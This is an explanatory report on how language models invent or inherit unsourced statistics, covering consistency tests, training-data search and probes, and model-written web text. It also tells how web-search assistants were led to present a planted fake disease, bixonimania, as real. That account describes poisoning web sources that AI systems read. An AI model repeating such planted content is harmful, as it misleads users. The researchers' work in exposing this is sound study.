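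The same study shows why accuracy alone can't prove that a model is recalling a figure. Assuming no later text slipped into its training, GPT-4o invented any closing value it gave for the S&P 500 share index on dates after October 2023. Without help, these values were wrong by 16.9% on average. When the researchers supplied the two previous days' closing values, the error fell to 0.64%, about the same as the 0.61% for dates inside the training period. The index seldom moves much in a day, so a value near the previous day's is usually close. Whether GPT-4o knew if the index had risen or fallen was a better test of memory. It got the direction right 54% of the time for the later dates, even with the two previous values, compared with 81% for the earlier dates.

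*Scalable Delphi* (2026) also found that models can estimate figures better than they recall them. When GPT-5.1 had to recall the published success rates of AI agents on a security test, it was wrong by 18.9 percentage points on average. Its average error was only 4.5 points when it could estimate each rate using other information, such as the other agents' results. Even with a much newer model, it can be unclear whether an accurate figure was recalled or estimated. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), gpt-6-luna was given undated prices, policy settings and headlines, and came within 2.2 points on average of a well-known American index of consumer confidence. The paper concludes that the model has usable knowledge of the period, but an economist could also make a fair estimate from those clues.

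### How newer models do

The best models still do badly on statistics that few people write about. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about Nigeria, mostly on population and health, and then on the same questions about the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 got 28 or 29% right for Nigeria and 66 to 79% for the other two countries.

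Claude Opus 5 then answered questions about all 54 African countries. It got 98% right on politics and 96% on culture, but only 26% on statistics. Afolabi and colleagues think the format of the data explains much of the gap. The figures are public, but most are in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mainly ordinary prose. Many may appear only once in the training data or not at all, which is the situation the singleton rate describes.

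The Nigerian result depends heavily on one survey report, which supplied 81 of the 100 answers. A model that had learned that report well would have scored far higher. The prompt also called for an answer and nothing else, and the grader counted refusals as wrong, so the scores don't separate false figures from admissions of ignorance.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of general factual knowledge, separates wrong answers from abstentions. Its net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest percentage of correct answers, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly.

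Gemini 4 Carbon does much better on this last measure, giving a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it fails to answer correctly. A model can achieve a low rate by declining often, and even the very small LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%. The questions aren't limited to statistics, but they show that models can abstain far more often than the four in Hung's audit did. The results also come from models working without the statistical databases that can supply a missing figure.

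### Asking the same question ten times

A model that has memorised a figure should give the same one each time, while a model that is guessing should give different ones. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) briefly describes two methods built on this idea. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, compares several answers to one question. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024, first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "80%" and "four-fifths" count as one answer. It then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

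H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group, and the sum runs over all the groups. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If nine of ten answers agree and one differs, then

H = −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 ≈ 0.33

If the ten answers consist of five different values given twice each, every group has a share of 0.2 and

H = −5 × 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61

Low entropy suggests that the model has a settled answer, but both inherited and invented figures can produce any of these results.

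| Ten answers | Entropy (nats) | If the figures are inherited | If the figures are invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | The training text agrees on one figure | The model makes the same estimate every time |
| Nine of one, one of another | 0.33 | One figure is far more common in the text | One guess is far more probable |
| Five each of two values | 0.69 | Two editions are equally common | Two guesses are equally probable |
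| Five values, twice each | 1.61 | Sources give many different figures | Many guesses are about equally probable |

Entropy also ignores how far apart the figures are. Ten different answers between 63.0% and 63.9% have an entropy of 2.30, while five answers of 10% and five of 90% have an entropy of only 0.69. Anyone using the test on statistics should check the spread of the answers too, or decide in advance how close two figures must be to count as the same.

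Answers also depend on a sampling setting called temperature, which controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. At zero it should always pick the most probable one, so ten identical answers would not help tell an invented figure from an inherited one. In practice, the answers of large commercial models still vary at zero. Crane and colleagues found that Claude's GDP answers for a given quarter had an average standard deviation of 0.76 points at zero and 0.79 at the normal setting.

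*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question on which a small Qwen model chose the wrong answer, D, with a token probability close to 1. Five further samples gave D, A, B, D and C, an entropy of 1.33 nats. Sampling from the same token probabilities would almost always have produced D, so the researchers presumably used different settings for those five samples.

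A false figure passes the test easily if it is widely repeated. If 90% of the training text on the subject gives 60,000 thoughts a day and the rest gives 70,000, the model will answer 60,000 about nine times in ten, for an entropy of about 0.33. A properly measured figure would have the same entropy if 10% of the text gave a single different figure.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Wrong answers had an average entropy of 0.115 and right ones 0.060. The AUC, which is the probability that a random wrong answer has a higher entropy than a random right one, was 0.58, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some sets of questions, nearly half of the unanimous answers are wrong.

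An invented figure can pass a consistency test if the model favours one guess. A model that fills in a country's missing internet figure for 2018 with the midpoint of the 2017 and 2019 figures will answer 63.1% all ten times, with an entropy of zero. Shao and colleagues measured a preference for small digits, which could also concentrate a model's guesses on a few values.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) argues that misleading patterns in training text can have a similar effect. In one test, researchers made up people by changing the middle names of people in the training data, then asked the model where the invented people were born. A model that had learned to associate a surname with a town could give the same birthplace every time for an invented person.

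Models that reason before answering may repeat themselves more when they are wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, which left the parameters unchanged. For each question, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers picked at random would match:

C = Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the total number of wrong answers and n is the number of times the model gave each distinct wrong answer. With four wrong answers, three of them identical, C is 6/12, or 0.5. Reasoning raised the average C in all ten comparisons, for instance from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. The models also made fewer errors when they reasoned. The questions were mathematical or multiple-choice, so the size of the effect for statistics is unknown. Still, ten matching figures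 from a reasoning model may be weaker evidence than they seem.

Larger models have this problem too. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer 16 times in a row. Semantic entropy can't flag such errors, because it is zero when every answer is the same. As models in the Qwen and Llama families grew from about one billion parameters to 72 billion, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but consistent errors did not.

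### Comparing different models

Separately trained models are less likely to share an arbitrary guess. Tan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1-70B on the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave one wrong answer. Llama consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. If two models from different developers both give an unusual figure such as 43.7%, they probably learned it from similar text.

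Agreement between models is better evidence that a figure was inherited from training text than that it is true. Developers train on much of the same web text, so their models are not independent sources.

Two models can also agree by making the same estimate. If both know the internet figures for 2017 and 2019, they may both answer 63.1% for 2018. They could also easily guess the same round number, such as 50%. When models disagree, they may be guessing, or one may have learned the figure first published and another the revised figure. The 9.6% comes from one pair of models on trivia or science questions, and the rate for statistics could be higher or lower.

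### Searching the training text

Researchers with access to the training text can search it for the figure. OLMoTrace, a tool from Liu and colleagues, searches all of the training text for an open model called OLMo 2, about 3.2 billion documents, and finds the longest passages of an answer that appear there word for word. Reading the whole collection for every search would be far too slow, so the developers sorted every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow it. The software can then look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

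Next, the software keeps the passages with the rarest combinations of words, up to one for every 20 tokens in the answer. It fetches up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how well they match the question and answer. The slowest steps, finding the passages and fetching the documents, took about 4.5 seconds for answers that averaged 458 tokens.

These choices suit distinctive phrases better than statistics. For a 458-token answer, the tool keeps at most 23 passages, so it may leave out a short one that contains a figure. It also excludes any passage with a full stop before its end. If the software treats a decimal point as a full stop, no match can contain all of "63.1%".

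Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. A model may write "63.1% of households were online" when its training text has "household internet access reached 63.1%." *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured a similar problem in computer code. After the researchers renamed variables, OLMoTrace did much worse than another method on passages of more than 15 tokens, because each new name broke the match.

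For statistics, the search engine underneath OLMoTrace would be more useful, because it can count how often any phrase appears. A researcher could count "60,000 thoughts", "70,000 thoughts" and other likely wordings, then compare their proportions with those in many sampled answers from the model. Close agreement would be good evidence that the model had inherited the figures.

A single match is much weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matching documents as the cause of an answer or as support for it. The model might have reached the figure some other way, and the document might itself be repeating an unsourced statistic.

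Finding no match suggests that the model invented the figure, but only if the search covered different wordings, roundings and units. A model that has read "100 miles" and answers "161 kilometres" has converted a figure rather than invented one. The method also requires the complete training text, which the developers of the most widely used models don't publish. Researchers can search a general web collection instead, as Ravichander and colleagues did, but a figure missing there may still have been in the training data.

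Invention is clearest when the researcher knows in advance that no text contains the answer. If a question asks about a date after the training data ended, or about a person who doesn't exist, any specific answer is invented. Researchers can use such questions to learn how readily a model invents figures, but not whether it invented a particular figure about a real subject.

### Signals inside the model

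Researchers who can inspect a model's internal state can train a probe, a small classifier that uses that state to predict whether an answer is right. On TruthfulQA, the probes in *The Confidence Manifold* had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.92, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy. Internal states evidently contain some information about errors that the model repeats with confidence.

Tan and colleagues found that probes also have trouble with consistent errors, particularly on unfamiliar questions. When they trained probes on one set of questions and tested them on another, the AUC was 0.86 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples but 0.69 to 0.79 for consistent ones. Adding a probe on a second model, which had processed the first model's answer, raised the AUC for consistent errors to between 0.79 and 0.88.

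Researchers train these probes on answers labelled right or wrong, so the probes estimate whether a figure is true, not where it came from. A false figure copied from a website gets the same label as one the model made up. To train a probe for origin, researchers would need examples of both copied and invented figures. They could perhaps get these by planting figures about some subjects in the training text, then asking the model about those subjects and about others for which the text gave no figures.

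Users of commercial models usually can't see the model's internal states, but they can ask how confident it is. Lopez-Lira and colleagues had GPT-4o rate its confidence in each figure from 0 to 100. If the ratings were reliable, errors would shrink as confidence rose, giving a correlation close to −1. For seven economic indicators in the training period, the correlations ranged from −0.42 to 0.09. Some errors were so small that the ratings had little to predict, but even the strongest correlation is modest.

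Some developers also let users see the probability of each token, but a high probability does not always indicate a correct answer. Althoubi found that when the smaller Qwen3 model gave its answer's tokens a high probability, the answer was more likely to be correct with reasoning off but less likely to be correct with reasoning on.

The subject of a question roughly indicates how likely a model is to invent the answer. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well 16 models recall academic references. Model size and how often the topic appeared in training text together explained about 60% of the variation in quality among the models. On rare topics, small models produced what the paper calls "templated fabrication", presumably references with the right form but false content.

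However, a model may be familiar with a subject without knowing the figures. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it recalled each of 180 papers and what effect size each had reported. The model said it recalled 14, but none of the effect sizes it gave for them was within 0.20 standard deviations of the original.

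## How assistants that search the web pick up unsourced figures

ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity can all search the web and include links in their answers. Many of the statistics that models get wrong are available online, so searching can make a model less likely to invent a figure. But it also exposes the model to any figure published online, including one posted the day before.

### From the question to the link

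Suppose a user asks how many thoughts people have in a day. The assistant first turns the question into one or more search queries, such as "average number of thoughts per day". That query is worded as if somebody has counted them. The query "has anyone measured thoughts per day" might find more sceptical pages, but the user didn't ask that.

A search engine then ranks web pages. Companies keep the details private, but a typical engine scores how closely a page matches the query in wording or meaning. It may also use the number of other sites that link to the page and how recent the page is. None of these factors shows whether a figure on the page has a source. Counting links can even favour an unsourced statistic, because each author in a citation chain may link to an earlier page.

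Most pages are too long to give to the model whole, so the software extracts passages and leaves out any caveats that appear elsewhere on the page. It may also separate a number in a table from its column heading, leaving the model to guess the year or the unit.

When the model writes the answer, it usually copies a figure that the retrieved passages state plainly. If they don't contain one, it may supply a figure from its training or invent one. If two passages disagree, it may choose one figure or blend the two.

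Finally, the assistant attaches the links. Some models insert a marker for the relevant passage as they write. Other systems compare each finished sentence with the passages and link to the closest match. Both methods can link a figure to a page that discusses the subject but doesn't contain the figure, which makes a figure the model invented look sourced. If the assistant copied the figure from a page, the link may lead to the right page, but the author of that page may have made the number up.

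### A disease that researchers planted on the web

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. They said that blue light from screens caused it and that its main sign was pink eyelids. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show her students how information gets from the web into a language model.

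The team published two blog posts and put two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post studies before peer review, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The journal *Nature* reported the experiment in April 2026.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-March | The team publishes its first blog posts |
| 13 April | Assistants describe bixonimania as a real condition |
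| 15 April | The preprint server receives the first paper |
| 26 April | The first paper goes online |
| 27 April | Perplexity states that the condition affects one person in 90,000 |
| 6 May | The second paper goes online |

Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the condition. The Argentine newspaper La Nación (2026) also reports the prevalence Perplexity gave.

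Perplexity almost certainly got that figure from something online. The abstract of the first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), states that the condition affects "roughly 1 in 90,000 individuals", and Perplexity is very unlikely to have produced the same number by chance one day after the paper appeared. The figure may instead have come from one of the blog posts, which was titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?" and could have put the number online in March. The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), gives no prevalence and appeared too late to be the source.

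The first paper gives the prevalence only once, in the abstract, and nothing else in it supports the figure. To calculate a prevalence, researchers divide the number of cases by the number of people they examined, and the paper gives neither number. It mentions "millions of images" of people exposed to blue light, but these people did not exist, and such a group would not have been a fair sample of the population.

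The paper contains many signs that it is a hoax. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". The results section contains the words "this entire paper is made up", and the acknowledgements include thanks to a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise. None of these jokes appear in the abstract. Its one obvious mistake is to describe light of 500 to 700 nanometres as blue, when that range runs from green to red. If an assistant's software extracted only the abstract, the model received a tidy clinical summary with a prevalence figure and an accuracy of 92%, but without the statement that the paper was made up.

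### Training or search?

The timing of the experiment suggests that assistants picked up the disease mainly by searching the web. Developers normally need months to collect text, train a model on it and release the result. Perplexity gave the prevalence one day after the paper went online, and the first assistants treated the disease as real about four weeks after the first blog posts. The route is less clear for ChatGPT, which could answer with or without a search. Osmanovic Thunström describes the experiment largely as a lesson about training data, though she also mentions that assistants take in information from the internet in real time. She knew that developers train models on Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and expected some filter to keep her papers out.

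Whether an assistant found a figure by searching or learned it in training affects how quickly anyone can correct the error. A search engine can drop a page as soon as somebody withdraws it, but a model that learned the figure in training may keep repeating it until its developer retrains or replaces it.

The wording of the question also made a difference. Some users asked about bixonimania by name. Hardly anyone else had used the word, so a search for it could return little except the planted texts. When Osmanovic Thunström described only her supposed symptoms, the assistant first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. Asking about an obscure statistic is more like asking about the disease by name, because the few pages that answer the question may all have copied the same number.

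The experiment is a demonstration and doesn't provide an error rate. The published accounts quote assistants that treated the disease as real, but they don't report how many times the team asked or how often an assistant expressed doubt.

### How people helped the disease along

The preprint server received the first paper, by Izgubljenovic and colleagues, on 15 April 2024 and approved it ten days later. Some researchers then cited the planted work. According to La Nación, a team at a medical institute in Mullana, India, wrote in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed Springer Nature journal, that bixonimania was an emerging form of dark pigmentation around the eyes.

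Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that this made the models treat the disease as more real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. That is plausible, but she gave no comparison of answers before and after the article. If she is right, the assistants were treating one invention as two sources, as readers did with the 80% biodiversity claim.

*Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026, after *Nature* asked about it. The notice, as quoted in Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, referred to "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". On 10 April 2026, three days after *Nature* published its report, the preprint server withdrew the second paper, by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), for "fabricated and non-authentic content". The paper had been online for almost two years, although its methods section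 describes the participants as "made-up individuals".

In 2026, Copilot described bixonimania as not yet a widely recognised diagnosis, and Perplexity called it an emerging term. When *Nature* asked ChatGPT about it in March, ChatGPT called it "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it again described the condition as real. The searches may have returned different pages on the two days, or the model may have generated a different answer from the same pages.

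Copilot's and Perplexity's replies are wrong, although they sound careful. "Not yet" and "emerging" imply that evidence is growing and that doctors may eventually accept the condition. A model given a few weak sources for a new term could easily produce such a reply, because real conditions also first appear in a few minor papers.

OpenAI responded that its technology had become "better at providing safe, accurate medical information". A Google spokesperson said that the company had always been open about the limits of generative AI, and that Gemini advises users to consult professionals on sensitive matters such as medicine. That advice may protect a patient, but it doesn't help a student or journalist who wants the prevalence for an article and has no reason to see a doctor.

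Assistants that search for bixonimania now will find many articles about the hoax, the kind of material that helped models reject myths in Koopman and Zuccon's tests. But bixonimania became famous because its inventors revealed what they had done. An unsourced prevalence figure for a real but little-known condition could stay online for years without any article questioning it.

### Whether models trust clinical documents more

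The bixonimania papers looked like academic work, but assistants were already treating the disease as real when only the blog posts were online. The experiment therefore can't show how much the academic format contributed to this.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026 on how language models handle false medical information. The models accepted it more often in hospital discharge notes than in social media conversations, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026).

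HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* describes the three kinds of text the researchers used. The first was real discharge notes, each with one false recommendation added. In an example from HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), the added line advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to "drink cold milk". The second was health discussions from public forums and social media, and the third was 300 invented cases that doctors had checked. The researchers presented each text once in neutral form and ten more times, each time with a different logical fallacy supporting the false claim. They recorded whether the model accepted the claim and whether it detected the fallacy.

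Researchers led by Mount Sinai's medical school tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts. If every model received all 11 versions of every text, there were about 15,000 texts. The school's own *Can Medical AI Lie?* instead gives nine models and more than a million prompts.

The clinical format may not fully explain why models accept false claims from discharge notes more often than from social media. In a discharge note, a single false line appears among true and relevant details about a patient. Many people may have already debunked a rumour on social media, which would make it easier for a model to reject. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would have to put the same false claim into both kinds of document.

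The fallacies allow a cleaner comparison, because the claim stayed the same while the argument for it changed. Most fallacies made models less likely to accept the claim, perhaps because a bad argument is easy to notice. Appeals to authority made them more likely to accept it. By contrast, when Slocum and colleagues trained models on false documents, naming a respected source made no real difference. A model may learn a claim equally well from any source and still give weight to authority when it reads a document during a conversation. But the two studies used different models and different claims, so this explanation is tentative.

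As the University of Nebraska Medical Center points out, the false information was in the prompts, so the models didn't have to search for it. This resembles the step in which an assistant writes an answer from retrieved passages. But a user who pastes in a hospital note implicitly vouches for it, which nobody does for a search result. The false content was also medical advice, and a model may treat a false percentage differently. The results give reason to suspect that an unsourced figure will get into answers more easily from an official-looking report than from a forum post, but the study didn't test this directly.

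### What checking a link can establish

An auditor can check a cited answer by opening the linked page and seeing whether it supports the sentence that cites it, as researchers have done with quotations in medical articles. This can expose an invented figure with an irrelevant link, but not an unsourced statistic that the assistant copied correctly. To catch the latter, the auditor also has to check whether the page contains a measurement or calculation that produced the figure, or leads to one.

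| Figure and link | Does the linked page state the figure? | Does it lead to a measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| An invented figure, linked to a page on the same subject | No | No |
| One in 90,000 people with bixonimania, linked to the first paper | Yes | No |
| 86 billion neurons in the brain, linked to the 2009 count | Yes | Yes |

If the auditor asked only the first question, an assistant that answered with the middle row's figure and link would get full marks for citation. A high score on such an audit therefore shows that an assistant copies and links accurately, but it doesn't show how good the sources are.

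The second question takes longer to answer because an auditor may have to check several pages and decide when to stop. A newspaper may cite a report, the report may cite a survey, and the survey's publisher may have released only a summary. An assistant could follow such a chain itself, but it would have to keep searching after finding a page that already seems to answer the question.

### The $67.4 billion that hallucinations are supposed to have cost

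Companies that write about AI often state that hallucinations cost businesses $67.4 billion worldwide in 2024. An early example is *The Hidden Cost Crisis*, which Nova Spivack of the company Mindcorp.ai published on 24 May 2025. Spivack attributes the figure to "recent comprehensive studies", but the only citation beside it is "AllAboutAI, 2025", a website. Another company, Four Dots, gives the same citation in a table of business costs.

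Later authors credit the people who repeated the figure. Parekh, in *$67.4 Billion in Losses Shows the Cost of Trusting AI Without Oversight*, attributes it to "research compiled by FourDots" and omits the year. Roaming Pigs' *AI Hallucinations in the Enterprise* attributes it to "Nova Spivack's research". Both attributions lead back to AllAboutAI, although they look like references to two separate pieces of research.

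The $67.4 billion figure can't be traced any further. None of these writers explains how AllAboutAI arrived at it, what it counted as a loss or which businesses it covered. AllAboutAI may have calculated the figure, so calling it invented would go too far. But no measurement has been found anywhere in this chain, and until one is, the figure belongs with the unsourced statistics.

There is good reason to doubt that anyone could estimate the total to the nearest $100 million, as the figure of $67.4 billion implies. Four Dots introduces its table by saying that most organisations have no structured process for measuring what these errors cost. ViviScape, which repeats the figure with no source beside it, writes that companies are paying a "hallucination tax they are not measuring". If companies don't measure their losses, a researcher would have to estimate the total from a survey or a model,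 and the result would have a wide margin of error.

A rough check of the kind Singer made on the heroin thefts is possible here. ViviScape also states that the average business user of AI spends 4.3 hours a week verifying its output, at a cost of about $14,200 a year per employee. At that rate, five million users would cost their employers

5,000,000 × $14,200 = $71 billion

a year in checking time alone. So either the $67.4 billion leaves out checking time, or it assumes fewer than five million such users in the whole world, or the two figures come from calculations that don't fit together. A reader can't tell which, because neither figure comes with a method.

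A second statistic on these websites seems to have changed as it spread. Four Dots, crediting the consultancy Deloitte, reports that 47% of executives use *unverified* AI content for decisions. Roaming Pigs states that 47% of enterprise users made major decisions based on *hallucinated* content. If both figures come from the same survey, the claim has changed from executives to enterprise users, and from unchecked content to false content. Unchecked content may well be correct, so the second claim is much more serious.

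ViviScape adds a new number to the chain, a projection that losses would grow to $112 billion in 2025, 66% more than the figure for 2024. Any error in the 2024 figure carries over to the projection, and later authors can now cite the two numbers as a trend.

When a user asks an assistant "How much do AI hallucinations cost businesses?", these articles match the question closely because they use the same words and contain a short sentence that answers it. An article explaining that nobody has measured the cost may rank just as well, but it has no number to extract. A model that has to write a direct answer from both may well lead with the $67.4 billion.

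This gives companies a reason to publish exact figures. Marketers already adapt web pages so that assistants will cite them, a practice known as generative engine optimisation. Measuring something new takes time and money, while copying a figure takes very little of either and may earn the same link. Writers who repeated the $67.4 billion figure may only have wanted to impress human readers, since a large, exact loss helps anyone arguing for more oversight of AI. Whatever their motive, they gain visitors when an assistant links to them, while a company that looked for the source, failed to find it and left the number out does not gain visitors this way.

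## What happens when model-written text returns to the web and to training data

When someone publishes a figure that a model invented, a later model trained on that page can learn and repeat it. How often this happens depends on how much model-written text the web contains and how that text affects later models. Researchers have estimated the amount of such text several times, but almost nobody has traced an invented figure from one model's output, through a published page, to a later model's output.

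### How much of the web models write

Recent estimates of how much web content is AI-written run from 10% to 50%, mainly because the researchers counted different pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages of all ages from the Common Crawl archive for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) used almost half a million English pages from the same archive. Two other studies looked only at new material. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled newly archived English websites for *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, and the marketing firm Graphite covered 55,400 articles with publication dates in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*.

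| Study | Text counted | Model-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
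| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

All four studies used detectors, programs that recognise wording typical of language models. Graphite counts articles that are mainly model-written, while the other figures include text that a person wrote and a model edited.

Pew's two figures differ because a random sample of the web contains many pages older than ChatGPT. But only 10 to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, so the 35% figure covers a minority of pages that may not be typical.

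The gap between Pew's 10% and the 32.8% from Visokay and colleagues is harder to explain, since both studies sampled English pages from one archive a month apart and relied mainly on the same detector, Open Pangram. Pew reported the share of pages that the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues corrected for its mistakes with a statistical model, whose basic idea is

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

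Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably false alarms. In the tests that Visokay and colleagues used, Open Pangram caught about 72.5% of fully model-written English text. Correcting Pew's 10% for both rates gives 9 / 71.5, or 12.6%. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which make up 42% of the archive. If such pages are equally common in English, and people wrote all of those in Pew's sample, leaving them out would raise the estimate to about 22%, still 11 points below Visokay and colleagues' 33%. The two teams set the detector differently, which may explain part of the gap, but nobody seems to have reconciled the results. For English pages of all ages, a range of 10 to 33% is safer than either number.

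Detectors also do much better on some pages than on others. Open Pangram raised false alarms on 4.5% of older English-only pages but on 28.5% of older bilingual ones, and it caught only 36% of the model-written text in a test of other languages. Graphite reports average error rates below 2% for each of its three detectors, but it didn't test model-written drafts that people had rewritten.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that the model-written share of all web text has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. Graphite finds that the model-written share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025. These findings can both be true, because the overall share can keep rising as new pages join the old ones. But a flat share of new articles wouldn't explain why growth has sped up.

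A later model is more likely to read some of these pages than others. According to Visokay and colleagues, 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites contain model-written text, compared with 11.6% on the most-linked sites and about 6% on American government and university sites. Graphite reports that articles written mainly by models rarely appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers. The share of pages containing model-written text therefore probably overstates how much of it assistants read when they search. An obscure statistic could be an exception, because a small company's blog may be the only page that mentions it.

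Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the share of model-written text in each of 33 monthly samples and the rate of false statements. They also found no significant drop in the number of links to other sites, although most Americans they surveyed believed that both problems were growing. With so few months to compare, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It also counted false statements of every kind, so it provides little evidence about figures in particular.

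### Invented references in scientific papers

The clearest measurement of invented content entering the permanent record concerns references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. Software looked up each title in two large databases and found 95.1% of them. A model then removed entries that weren't academic works, such as web pages, and corrected badly extracted titles so they could be searched again. The last check was a search of Google Scholar.

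Some real works always fail such a search because they are obscure or because the software misread the title. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the fairly stable rate of missing references before late 2022 as a baseline and attributed only the excess to language models. Suppose 10 references in 1,000 failed the search before ChatGPT and 14 in 1,000 fail now. They would attribute four of the 14 to models, without judging any particular reference to be invented.

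| Archive | Excess of missing references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published medical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data end in August 2025. If the trend continued through December, the four archives gained 146,932 non-existent references that year. Many papers contained one or two, and few had mostly invented references. One would expect this pattern if authors accept a model's suggestions and check only some of them.

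The method depends on the baseline staying constant. If authors had begun to cite more obscure works after 2022, it would count some of those works as invented. But the excess was larger in subfields and papers whose wording suggested heavier use of language models, which supports the researchers' explanation.

The audit's method makes its total too low. The audit checked only titles, so a real title with an invented journal or page number passed. It also counted a work as real if Google Scholar showed the same title in the reference lists of several papers. An invented reference could therefore pass once enough authors had copied it, so the audit would miss the most widely copied ones. The bixonimania preprints would also pass, because they exist and only the disease is fictitious.

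Existing safeguards stop few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. The papers that moderators reject contain more invented references than the ones they accept. But moderators don't set out to check reference lists, so they probably catch invented references by rejecting papers that are poor in other ways.

The researchers also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing references that the search could not find with the versions later published in journals, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Some references that the search can't find are to real works, which an editor has no reason to remove. Unless the calculation fully allows for these, the survival rate of invented references will be somewhat lower than 85.3%.

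*The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports apparently contrary evidence from Grounded AI, a company that sells a reference-checking tool. The company flags about ten times as many suspect references in manuscripts submitted to publishers as in published work, and its chief executive concludes that publishers catch a large proportion of them. But many submissions are never published, whereas the 85.3% comes only from papers that journals accepted. Journals could reject most of the worst manuscripts and still leave the references in accepted papers largely unchecked.

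For the same article, *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI screened about 4,000 publications from 2025. Reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found at least one apparently non-existent reference in 65. Applied to the roughly seven million scholarly publications of that year, this rate gives

65 / 4,000 × 7,000,000 ≈ 114,000

publications. That total counts publications, while Zhao and colleagues count references, so the two shouldn't be compared directly. It is also likely to be too low, because nobody checked the other 3,900 by hand.

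Neither study measured invented statistics, which are harder to check than references. A cited work can usually be found in a large database if it exists, but no database lists every statistic that anyone has measured, so invented statistics can't be counted the same way. The checks also didn't test whether a real paper supports the figure it is cited for. The audit shows that large numbers of invented details can get past authors, moderators and editors, but not how often invented statistics do.

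Some invented references already appear in Google Scholar, where Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that match no real publication and are listed only because other papers cite them. Authors may have copied these references from one another, as they did with misprints long before language models. Similar models could also have given different authors the same invented reference. Anyone who looks up one of these titles now finds an entry that seems to confirm that the work exists.

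### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of rare content and variety when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues brought it to wide attention in 2024, reporting "irreversible defects" (quoted in *Context Collapse*, 2026). The basic mechanism doesn't require a language model or any false statements.

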